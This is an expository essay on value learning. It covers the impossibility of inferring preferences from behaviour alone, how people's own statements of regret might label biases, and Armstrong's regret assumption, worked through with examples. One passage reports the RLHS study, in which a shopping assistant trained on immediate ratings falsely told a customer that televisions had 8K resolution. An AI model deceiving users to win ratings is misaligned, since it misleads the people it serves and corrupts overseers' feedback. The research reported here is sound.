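# People's statements about their own mistakes as evidence for identifying human biases

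## Why a value learner needs to know which choices were mistakes

Value learning is a branch of AI research that tries to build systems, called value learners, that work out what a person wants from what the person does and says. The designers of a value learner don't have to write down the person's goals in advance, which is harder than it sounds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an old complaint from the field that nobody knows what formula to give a robot that has to scramble an egg.

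The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a person's choices and searches for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function formally represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Economists have fitted such functions to people's choices for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields share much of their mathematics. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose so as to maximise their expected reward given what they believe, and they attribute whatever this assumption doesn't explain to random shocks.

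This can work very well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But choosing a route is a narrow task. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the method succeeds where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, and he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

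A bias is a systematic gap between what a person does and what would best serve their reward function, and it does not average out with more data the way random error does. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that if a bias keeps someone from choosing an option they prefer, a learner that treats errors as noise may conclude that they don't prefer it.

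A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes too. If a system is supposed to make better decisions than the person does, it needs a way to identify which parts of the person's behaviour to drop, and more accurate prediction does not provide one. Christiano describes an easy version of the problem, in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner would still have to find out what the person wants, and he considers that problem wide open.

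### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved that this worry is justified. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The person's behaviour, π, is a rule that fixes which action they take in each situation. A planner–reward pair is one complete explanation of the person, and it is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

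The learner sees the behaviour π but never the planner p or the reward function R. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the best case for the learner, in which it already knows π perfectly and further observation could teach it nothing. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π for every R, including the one in question.

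Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because a planner that ignores what the person wants can reproduce the behaviour exactly, whatever the reward function is. Nobody believes that people plan this way, but the reason for rejecting such a planner must come from something other than the behaviour.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because it doesn't change the best action. Two reward functions may also have the same best actions in one environment and different ones in another, but watching the person in more environments can tell them apart. That remedy can fail when the person's biases are unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) considers a learner that watches one person use the same planner across many tasks. The learner could still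 conclude that the person is minimising the negative of their true reward function, because that explanation predicts everything the person does.

A system that has no idea which reward function is right could do a lot of damage. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about regret, the shortfall from the best attainable outcome. Whatever such a system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible.

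Mindermann and Armstrong then give three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any behaviour but explain no one's, and a method for negating both parts of a sensible pair.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do |
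| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person dislikes everything they do and always picks the worst |
| −p, the reverse of a sensible planner p | −R, the negative of a sensible reward function R | The person wants the opposite of what a sensible observer would think |

The last row yields π because −p is defined as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. When −p receives −R, it flips the sign back to R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

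An explanation that reverses the sign of someone's reward function can still be plausible. In an appendix to the preprint of the same paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, trust his confidence more than the odds, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand. One could watch her play other hands, but they note that people who read each other's motives that way are already making many assumptions.

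### Why preferring the simpler explanation does not help

A learner that prefers simple explanations would not necessarily reject these degenerate pairs, though they may seem contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and the degenerate pairs are very simple by that measure.

Any compatible pair already contains a recipe for the behaviour: apply p to R and out comes π. A program for π therefore needs to be hardly longer than a program for the simplest compatible pair, whichever pair that is. With π in hand, a few more lines build any of the degenerate pairs. "Always return π, and want nothing" is barely longer than π. So all three lie within a small constant of the simplest pair. The sign-flipped pair costs two minus signs more than the pair it reverses. (All this presumes a reasonable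 programming language. Somebody could rig one in which the right answer is a single character long, and what makes a language reasonable is itself an open problem.)

The next step in the argument is weaker. Mindermann and Armstrong also claim that the pair a sensible judge would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record every bias and its size. Their example is anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay. This effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to include that difference. They offer the claim as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and one can doubt it, because a very complicated pair can still be the shortest program that produces equally complicated behaviour. But even if the sensible pair is the shortest, it is shorter than its own negative by only two minus signs,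 and a change of programming language could erase that difference. I think that margin is too small to justify giving a system control of anything.

Other complexity criteria work little better. In the preprint, a criterion that counts running time as well as length still fails to exclude the degenerate pairs, although for two of them this holds only if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex does exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it probably lets in mixtures, such as a pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

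The learner lacks a normative assumption, which is one that cannot be derived from observation and that favours one planner–reward pair over another that predicts the same behaviour. People evidently share some of these assumptions, or they could not agree as often as they do about who is being foolish. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for engineers. The designer can assume a planner, or the system can learn one from behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known. The paper cites a proof by Skalse and Abate (2022) that assuming the wrong planner almost always yields a wrong reward function. Learning from known rewards works for a robot arm that has to reach a target, but it is much harder to see where the known rewards would come from when the question is how somebody ought to spend an evening.

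### Maya's evenings

Suppose a value learner observes Maya's dinners over 100 evenings. Each evening she either cooks or orders takeaway. She orders takeaway on 32 of the 40 evenings when she is tired (80 per cent) and on 18 of the 60 evenings when she is rested (30 per cent).

One explanation, the error account, is that tiredness makes her err. She would be better off cooking about as often on tired evenings as on rested ones, but fatigue makes her more likely to order takeaway. The other explanation, the effort account, is that she values saved effort more when she is tired, so takeaway is the better choice on those evenings.

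A standard planner in inverse reinforcement learning, the noisily rational one, makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, only the gap between their values matters. The gap in favour of takeaway has to be about −0.85 for her to choose it 30 per cent of the time, and about +1.39 for her to choose it 80 per cent of the time, so tiredness has to add about 2.23. The error account treats the 2.23 as a bias in the planner and keeps her reward function the same every evening. The effort account puts it in the reward function and gives the planner no bias. Both accounts give 30 and 80 per cent exactly, and so does every division of the 2.23 between planner and reward function. Data from another thousand evenings would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not help determine how to divide it.

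Which account is right affects how an assistant should help Maya. At her rested rate, she would have ordered on about 12 of the 40 tired evenings, so on the error account about 20 of her orders were mistakes, and a helpful assistant might keep soup in the freezer. On the effort account, tiredness didn't cause any mistaken orders, and the assistant should have the menu ready when she gets home.

The same ambiguity arises in economics. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) considers people whose preferences may change between gathering information and deciding. The earlier preferences seem the right standard for a person's welfare if the change comes from giving in to temptation, but the new ones seem right if it comes from changed circumstances, such as illness or parenthood. A change caused by tiredness could be put in either category. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017),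 an essay, gives a simpler example, in which a machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch and then presses another. Flipping the switch may have coerced the machine, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys. The machine's complete program is available for inspection, but it is consistent with all three interpretations.

A learner can distinguish between accounts like Maya's if its designers supply a list of possible biases in advance. Evans and colleagues did this with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. They gave their model the trips of a simulated diner who chose a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a roundabout route that avoided passing a donut shop. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the café, while a version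 without the bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café, give or take 7 points, which does not exclude an even split. The method can identify a preference for the option chosen less often, but only because the researchers specified the bias beforehand.

### The remark as a label

The same paper describes someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regards the smoking as regrettable. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value. The wish and the regret would lead a friend to see the smoking as a lapse, but the algorithm that Evans and colleagues built works from actions alone and doesn't receive this other evidence.

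Suppose that Maya, the morning after ordering a takeaway when tired, says, "I chose badly because I was tired." This is an error report, a statement in which a person says that one of their own choices was a mistake, whether or not they give a cause. Under the proposal, the learner treats the report as a label. It marks that evening's order as an error, records tiredness as the cause, and looks for a planner that makes mistakes on the choices labelled as errors. On its face, Maya's remark supports the error account.

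Saying that last night's dinner was a mistake is also a smaller task for Maya than fully describing her preferences. People differ widely in how well they can describe their preferences, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports a finding by Imas and colleagues (2025) that these differences affect economic outcomes when an AI agent acts on what people have told it.

Still, Maya's remark is also part of her behavior. *The Specification Trap* (2025) treats corrections and stated preferences, like choices, as descriptive data, and notes that a person may rank one option over another because of a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. A planner that produces takeaway orders can also produce remarks about them, for reasons other than the remarks' truth. Mindermann and Armstrong themselves warn against simply adopting a person's assessment of their own rationality,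 because it varies with the person's history and with how the question is worded.

Does Maya's remark help the learner decide between the error account and the effort account? If so, what must the learner assume about the remark to use it as evidence?

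## Working out what "I chose badly" claims

Maya's remark supports the error account only if she means that ordering was the wrong decision for her that evening. She could mean something else. Perhaps the food arrived cold, or she thought there was nothing to cook and found eggs in the fridge the next morning. She may no longer want what she wanted last night, or she may have given in to a craving she had resolved at lunch to resist. Or perhaps her flatmate was hoping for a home-cooked dinner, and Maya is apologising. People say "I chose badly" in all these cases, and a learner that always takes it as a sign of bias will attribute biases to Maya that she doesn't have.

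### Where a choice can go wrong

Economists face a version of the value learner's problem when they assess taxes on sugary drinks or "nudges" towards better choices, because such policies assume that people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) splits a decision into three parts to locate what can go wrong. The person has to work out which options exist and what each would lead to (characterization), have criteria for ranking the options by their consequences (normative judgment), and find and take the highest-ranked option (optimization).

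Let X be the available options, I the person's information, and F(· | x; I) the probabilities of the consequences if the person picks option x. Let u score those probabilities by what the person cares about, much as a reward function would. The best choice is the x in X with the highest u(F(· | x; I)). Characterization fails when the person has the wrong options in mind or expects the wrong consequences. Judgment fails when the person applies a different standard, v, instead of u. Optimization fails when the person doesn't find or doesn't take the best option. If we model the person as a planner with a reward function, all three are failures of the planner.

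Suppose Maya means that she decided poorly given what she knew. She remembered the pasta in her cupboard and would have preferred it, but she ordered anyway. That is an optimization failure, and the proposal relies on her meaning this. To rule out a random slip, the learner should check whether she makes the same complaint after many tired evenings and few rested ones.

If Maya means that she believed something false, we need to know what information she had, because the probabilities in F depend on it. Say a restaurant promises delivery in twenty minutes and takes an hour. If she has never ordered from it before, she characterized her options as well as anyone could. If it took an hour on each of her last ten orders and she still expected twenty minutes, she misread evidence she already had, and will probably do so again. Only the second kind of false belief indicates a bias. Even then,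 ordering may have been the right choice. Bernheim and colleagues point out that people sometimes pick the best option for a wrong reason, and Maya might have ordered just as happily had she expected to wait an hour.

A change of taste involves no failure. If Maya wanted curry last night but has gone off it this morning, her order matched her preferences at the time. The learner can infer her current preferences from the remark, but would be wrong to label last night's order an error.

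Temptation is harder to classify. Say Maya planned at lunch to cook, craved curry at seven, ordered it knowing the price, and this morning agrees with her lunchtime self. In the economists' scheme this would be a judgment failure, in which the craving replaced u with v. But Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a failure. They ask what evidence could show that a person who understood the options perfectly and chose the best by their own criteria should have had different criteria. People who claim that others drink too much soda because they give too little weight to health usually argue that the drinkers overlook or underestimate the health risks, which is a characterization failure. Somebody who knows all the risks and still thinks the drink is worth it can't be refuted with facts. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the search for improvable choices should concentrate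 on characterization and optimization.

Their doubt applies less to Maya, because she herself says that her criteria were wrong. Yet she says it after breakfast, when she isn't hungry, and it isn't obvious why her preferences then should overrule her preferences at seven. The same difficulty arises over much longer periods. An employee might say every January that she ought to save more for retirement but never raise her pension contribution. She may want to save more and fail to act on it, or she may be repeating an ideal she thinks she should hold, while her contribution reflects what she is willing to give up. Her statement identifies a bias only if the learner makes the normative assumption that her stated wish is the standard and her conduct falls short of it.

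### When tiredness is a cost

Bernheim and colleagues mostly avoid the word "mistake" and instead call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect reasoning would have chosen differently. Every mistake is improvable, but some improvable choices aren't mistakes, because thinking takes effort. If the effort saved by a mental shortcut outweighs the loss in the quality of the choice, taking the shortcut is the best the person can do, even though a perfect reasoner could do better.

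This matters for the second half of Maya's remark. Suppose she knows what is in her kitchen but has to think to work out whether it adds up to a quick meal. One time in four, she would come up with a meal worth 8 units more to her than takeaway, so thinking gains her 2 units on average, before counting the effort. On a tired evening, the effort is as bad for her as losing 3 units of whatever she values, so she is right to order without thinking. On a rested evening, it is only as bad as losing 1 unit, so she should think it over.

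The morning after one of those tired evenings, she sees the eggs and the leftover rice and says, "I chose badly because I was tired." She made no mistake, though in a sense she is right on both counts, since a better dinner was available and tiredness explains why she missed it. Her choice was improvable, and an assistant that did the thinking for her would be worth 2 units to her on an average tired evening.

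So "I was tired" can describe three different situations, even if tiredness really was the cause (which needs a test of its own):

- Tiredness made cooking itself too unpleasant to be worth it (the effort account), and no amount of clever reasoning would have improved on her order.
- Tiredness made thinking expensive, so she sensibly didn't think. The choice was improvable but not a mistake.
- Tiredness made her skip thinking that would have been worth the effort, or ignore what she had already worked out. That was a mistake.

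The economists prefer "improvable" partly because it is hard to establish whether a given shortcut was worth taking. A value learner doesn't always need to know this either. An assistant that can plan a dinner with almost no effort shouldn't copy Maya's shortcut, whether or not it was sensible for her. But the assistant does need to know whether the shortcut was sensible before urging her to think harder when she is tired, because in the example above, thinking harder would make her worse off.

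Mistaking a choice's downside for an error can also mean losing good evidence about what a person values. In the method that Bernheim and colleagues describe, an economist removes choices flagged as mistakes from that evidence and keeps the rest, without certifying that the rest are sound. A test that misses many improvable choices can still be useful, provided it seldom flags good ones. By that standard, the times Maya says "I chose badly" and means something else are a bigger problem for a learner than the mistakes she doesn't mention. Those omissions still matter, because the learner will underestimate any bias she rarely mentions.

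### Bad choices and bad luck

A good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Psychologists have good evidence that people nonetheless judge decisions partly by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, though 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician went ahead, and the man recovered in one version and died in the other. Every student rated both versions, at different points in the series. Across seven such pairs, students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of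 comparisons and the unsuccessful one higher in 9 per cent.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. The ratings of those seven still depended on the outcome. Four students said they hadn't taken outcomes into account, but all four had.

An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A crash, for example, is some reason to suspect that the engineers ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by stating the odds, and in another experiment they used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so there was nothing more to know. In one case, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 people rated his decision slightly good on average when he won (7.5) and slightly bad when he got nothing (−6.5). When he took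 the safe $200 instead, people rated that decision lower if he then found out that the gamble would have won (9.3) than if it would have lost (15.1).

In their last experiment, the better decision led to the worse result. Each of 111 students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of red, and makes less sense after a red one. So a classmate who lost both draws had decided better than one who won both. Of the students who read about the wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about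 the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Unlike the original students, most of these participants thought they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 answered below the middle of a five-point scale on that question, and the average in every group was above 4.

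They answered after giving their ratings and may have been defending those ratings. Still, many people appear to think that a bad result is part of what makes a choice bad. Someone who thinks this and says "I chose badly" after a cold dinner has reported her opinion accurately. The learner makes a mistake if it interprets her statement as a claim about her reasoning.

All of these experiments concern other people's decisions, whereas an error report concerns the speaker's own. Aiyer and colleagues describe the 1988 work as covering both, but Baron and Hershey write that they did not test people's judgments of themselves. Maya doesn't have to guess what she knew when she ordered, which might reduce outcome bias, but her memory of it may be unreliable. In a 1975 study that Baron and Hershey describe, Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended and asked what odds they would have given that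 ending if they hadn't been told. They named higher odds than people who hadn't been told. There is also some evidence from basketball coaches, who review their own decisions for a living. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it carried little information.

Outcome bias could lead a learner to conclude wrongly that fatigue biases Maya's choices. Suppose that half of all deliveries arrive cold, that she knows this and thinks takeaway worth the risk, and that she says "I chose badly" after every cold delivery and at no other time. The learner then hears 16 error reports about her 32 orders on tired evenings and 9 about her 18 on rested ones. She therefore reports errors on 40 per cent of all tired evenings and 15 per cent of all rested ones, which is the pattern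 a bias caused by fatigue would produce. The percentages differ only because she orders more often when she is tired, and she reports an error after half her orders on both kinds of evening.

### Excuses and apologies

People also talk about their mistakes to repair relationships. *Motivated explanation*, a paper on self-serving reasoning, includes "Sorry; I'm just very stressed today" among the excuses people use to reduce their responsibility for what they did. Such an excuse suggests that the speaker didn't fully choose the action, or that circumstances partly explain it. It can be insincere, but the paper notes that people sometimes explain themselves this way in good faith, to themselves as well as to others. Maya may sincerely believe that tiredness was to blame and still have settled on that explanation because it is comfortable.

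People often give a cause when they apologise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Too Late To Apologize* describes a survey in which Mroz and Allen asked hundreds of employed adults about their last workplace meeting. Of those who remembered somebody arriving late, about 70 per cent said the latecomer had both apologised and given an excuse. Respondents also thought better of colleagues who did both than of colleagues who only gave an excuse or said nothing. So people have a reason to name a cause whenever they apologise, even if they have not thought much about what it was.

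Listeners draw conclusions about responsibility from regret. In an experiment in *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions*, participants attributed more agency in a situation to a friend who expressed regret than to a friend who expressed anger (r = 0.47, a fairly large effect). Which emotion the friend expressed didn't significantly affect how much participants blamed uncontrollable circumstances. If Maya's flatmate hears her this way, Maya accepts responsibility for the missed dinner when she says "I chose badly" and disclaims some of it when she adds "because I was tired". She could have good social reasons to say both without holding any view on whether ordering was the best thing for her to do.

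An excuse may be true, but Maya would often offer it whether or not she had chosen badly, so it gives the learner little evidence. If she apologises to her flatmate after nine in ten bad orders and eight in ten sound ones, an apology multiplies the odds that the order was bad by only 9/8. Her error reports would probably also cluster around choices that affected somebody else. A learner could check for this by comparing what she says to her flatmate with what she writes in a private diary, although a diary won't remove the excuses she makes to herself.

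### Verdicts after the fact

The verdicts people give after seeing how things turned out include some of the best evidence about what they want, as recent work on training chatbots shows. A learner therefore shouldn't ignore all such verdicts, despite the evidence on outcome bias.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a person who rates advice on the spot is predicting how well it will work, and that the chatbot's words can distort the prediction. To study this, they had a large language model play customers who asked a shopping assistant for advice and rated it. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customers couldn't.

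The researchers also scored what each customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

When the researchers trained the assistant on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had 8K resolution, when none did. The researchers then changed one step, showing raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before they gave their rating. With this training, the true score rose above zero, and the assistant said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues report that their approach also improved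 satisfaction and objective results in an online study with human participants.

They explain the difference with two quantities. The foresight value of an interaction is the benefit the customer expects, averaged over the situations the customer now believes possible. The hindsight value is the same benefit averaged over situations drawn from a separate model of the world, which the conversation can't influence. A persuasive lie raises the foresight value but doesn't change the model's predictions about the products. They also simulate many outcomes, so one piece of bad luck has little effect on the total.

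Hindsight is good evidence about values because a customer with the television in front of her no longer has to guess whether it suits her. It is much worse evidence about bias. Suppose the deceived customer says, "I chose badly." The learner should record that she wants 8K and didn't get it. But buying the television was reasonable if she had no cause to doubt the assistant. A learner that labels the purchase an error will infer that she is bad at choosing televisions, when the actual problem was that the assistant lied to her.

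Chance produces the same confusion. Suppose 100 people take an 80 per cent chance of $300 over a certain $200. Around 20 of them get nothing, and each says, "I chose badly." The learner can correctly infer that these people would rather have $200 than nothing. But if it counts each remark as evidence of a mistaken choice, it will infer that people who take this gamble choose wrongly one time in five. It might then steer everyone towards the certain $200. The gamble is worth $240 on average, so this would cost them an average of $40 each.

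The learner should therefore use a verdict given after the consequences to help estimate the reward function, and should count it against the planner only if the person would have given the same verdict without knowing the result. The learner could check this by asking Maya what she thinks of her order before the food arrives and again the next morning. If she changes her mind after a cold delivery but not after a hot one, the delivery is probably why. If she already disapproves of the order while she waits for it, bad luck can't explain her disapproval.

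### Questions that separate the readings

Several readings can be true at once, as when Maya gives in to a craving and the curry also arrives cold. A learner can ask her which she means. The learner would need some reason to trust her answers too, since they would also be statements about her own choices, but each would concern only one claim.

| What Maya may mean | Where the fault lies | Does it mark a bias? | Follow-up question |
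|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was poor given what I knew | Optimization | Yes, if it recurs | "Going only by what you knew when you ordered, what should you have done?" |
| The outcome was bad | Nowhere in the decision | No | "Would you say the same if the food had arrived hot and on time?" |
| I believed something false | Characterization | Only if she had the information to know better, and it recurs | "What did you expect when you ordered, and what made you expect it?" |
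| My tastes have changed | Nowhere | No | "Did you want takeaway earlier that day as well, when you weren't hungry?" |
| I was tempted, and I side with my earlier self | Judgment, if anywhere | Only if the learner assumes that the earlier self sets the standard | "At lunch, would you have asked a friend to stop you from ordering?" |
| Cooking was too much effort, and I wish it hadn't been | Nowhere | No | "Do you wish that you had cooked, or that you hadn't been so tired?" |
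| I didn't think it through, because thinking was too much effort | Optimization, though the shortcut was sensible | It was improvable, but not a mistake | "Next time you're that tired, should you make yourself think, or would you only want someone to do it for you?" |
| I'm sorry, or please don't blame me | Not a claim about the decision | No | "Would you call it a mistake if it had affected nobody else?" |

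## What the assumption that stated regret is accurate settles

Suppose Maya answers all these follow-up questions and makes it clear she means that she should have cooked, given only what she knew when she ordered. That is the claim the error account needs. It still doesn't rule out the effort account, because her remarks are also behaviour, and the impossibility proof applies to them as well as to her orders.

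If she was right to order, we only have to explain why she says otherwise. She may be insincere, because she likes to sound modest or wants sympathy. Or she may be inept, and have said the opposite of what she meant, which was that she had chosen well. Nobody would take this second explanation seriously, even though it predicts every word she says.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, illustrate the same problem with a spelling bee. Someone who has to spell "normative" gets as far as "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, turns red and looks at his feet. Any spectator can tell that he wanted to get it right. But swearing and blushing are also behaviour, and the proof shows that behaviour alone can't establish what he wanted. The spectators must be adding a normative assumption that shame and regret carry information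 about a person's reward function.

### Assumption or definition

In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Stuart Armstrong proposes that a learner take people's feelings and expressions of regret as true information about what they want, and he works out what this assumption would settle.

Designers can build in the assumption that stated regret is accurate in two equivalent ways. If the error account and the effort account predict Maya's orders and remarks equally well, a learner that starts with even odds between them will never change those odds through observation alone. The designers can add a rule that multiplies the odds of the error account by nine once Maya says she chose badly. Or they can leave the updating unchanged and start the learner at nine to one in favour of the error account, on which her remark is accurate. Either way, the learner ends up 90 per cent sure of the error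 account. Armstrong notes that sometimes only one of the two versions is practical to compute.

The nine doesn't come from data, and no data could correct it. Armstrong concludes from this that a normative assumption is part of the definition of Maya's reward function, rather than a method for finding her true one. On his view, the assumption therefore can't be correct or incorrect, and we can only judge whether it gives a good definition.

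A reader of the post objected that this assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no independent facts about value for a definition to get right. A realist could accept all the mathematics and still hold that there is a fact about whether Maya was better off cooking. The regret assumption would then be a true or false belief about that fact, which her behaviour can't confirm. In the published version of the proof, Mindermann and Armstrong describe normative assumptions as encoding beliefs about which reward functions are more likely, which is closer to how a realist would put it.

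The disagreement affects how a learner should be designed. If Maya's remarks define what she wants, a learner that has heard them all cannot be wrong about it, but if they are only evidence, the learner should keep some doubt however many it hears. Armstrong's own test, whether a definition is good in our judgement, also seems to support keeping some doubt, because it measures the definition against something other than itself.

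### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's example is deliberately tiny. Someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and afterwards says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". The two sentences have no built-in meaning. They are noises that the person may like or dislike making. Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe the reward function:

- α is how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone.
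- β is how much more they value saying "happy" than saying "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is what receiving the sword adds to β.
- δ is what receiving the iPhone adds to β.

Armstrong allows two planners, a rational one that always takes the better option and an anti-rational one that always takes the worse.

Suppose the person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. After the sword, saying "happy" is worth β + γ more than saying "unhappy", so a rational person says it only if β + γ ≥ 0. After the iPhone, the difference is β + δ, so a rational person says "unhappy" only if β + δ ≤ 0. An anti-rational person chooses the statement that is worth less, so they would say the same things only if β + γ ≤ 0 and β + δ ≥ 0.

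None of these conditions involves α. Chance picks the gift, so the person's actions do not depend on which gift they want, and both planners are consistent with a preference for either gift. Under the regret assumption, the learner takes the complaint about the iPhone at face value, which adds the condition α ≥ 0.

| Planner | (α, β, γ, δ) | β + γ | β + δ | The person | With α ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
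| Rational | (1, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | Wants the sword and says so | Stays |
| Rational | (−1, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 | Wants the iPhone and lies about it | Goes |
| Anti-rational | (1, 0, −1, 1) | −1 | 1 | Wants the sword, tries to lie and fails | Stays |
| Anti-rational | (−1, 0, −1, 1) | −1 | 1 | Wants the iPhone, tries to say so and fails | Goes |

The last person in the table is the same as the first, but with the planner reversed and the sign of every number flipped. A preference for simple explanations can't distinguish the two, but the assumption that stated regret is accurate can.

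But the assumption doesn't rule out the failed liar, who wants the sword and would rather hide it. This person would gain 1 by complaining about the sword and 1 by pretending to like the iPhone. Being anti-rational, they do the opposite both times and tell the truth by accident. So the assumption settles which gift the person wants, but not how strongly they want it or which planner they have. Since biases belong to the planner, the learner still can't tell whether the person is any good at getting what they want.

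### Letting the person try for the sword

Armstrong fixes this by letting the person influence the draw. Suppose there are two levers, one that raises the chance of a sword to 70 per cent and one that lowers it to 30. A person who later says they wanted the sword looks rational if they pulled the first lever and anti-rational if they pulled the second.

The person now makes two kinds of decision, and a planner could handle one well and the other badly. Somebody who pulls the right lever might still be trying to lie and failing. But a planner that is rational about everything is simpler to describe than one that is rational about levers and anti-rational about speech, and this advantage grows as the experimenter repeats the test in different forms. Armstrong concludes that if the person's expressions of regret are always accurate (the assumption) and their actions keep matching them (the observation),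 the person is most likely rational.

His conclusion depends on considering only a few planners. The indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function, would pass every test if it were put back on the list. It can produce lever pulls and praise for swords even when the person does want the sword. This matters less than it did before, because once the learner knows that the person wants the sword, pulling the lever that favours the iPhone is an error whichever planner produced it. The remaining problem is that the indifferent planner doesn't explain the error in a way that would carry over to a new situation.

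### From an unwanted gift to a bad choice

Nobody in the original example has made a mistake about the gift. A person who says "I'm unhappy" after losing a coin toss is complaining about luck, while Maya is talking about her own choice. Armstrong later returned to this difference. He thinks regret is one of the main reasons people see themselves as wanting things, usually the opposite of what they regret. When people regret what they did rather than how it turned out, because they knew better at the time or didn't stop to think, the regret also leads them to see themselves as partly irrational.

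The same algebra applies if α now stands for how much more Maya values cooking than takeaway on one tired evening. She orders takeaway, and at breakfast she says she chose badly. If her remark is accurate, α is positive, so her order went against her reward function and the effort account fails for that evening. Under this assumption, the learner can infer more about the planner than it could with the gift, because it has an action to compare with the reward.

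However, a preference for simpler explanations now counts against the sensible interpretation. The words of the person who pulled the sword lever matched their actions, so one rational planner explained both. Maya's words conflict with her actions, so a planner that is rational about everything can't explain them, but one that is anti-rational about everything can. Under that explanation, she wanted to cook but ordered, then wanted to defend the order but confessed. To get the interpretation most people would accept, the learner needs a planner that fails in the evening and works at breakfast, which takes longer to describe.

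More data can fix this if some of it is about good choices. If Maya cooks on a rested evening and says the next morning that she's glad she did, she can't be anti-rational about everything. A short rule, "she errs when she is tired", then explains the orders. It also explains why her remarks are accurate, as long as she makes them when she's rested. A learner that gets remarks from Maya only when something has gone wrong wouldn't have this evidence.

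### When people don't mean it

So far the person's regret has always been accurate. Armstrong says the regret assumption is "kinda" correct. Whether it holds depends on whether the person is speaking privately, whether they are talking about this gift or another one, and whether a beloved but formal relative has just handed them the gift.

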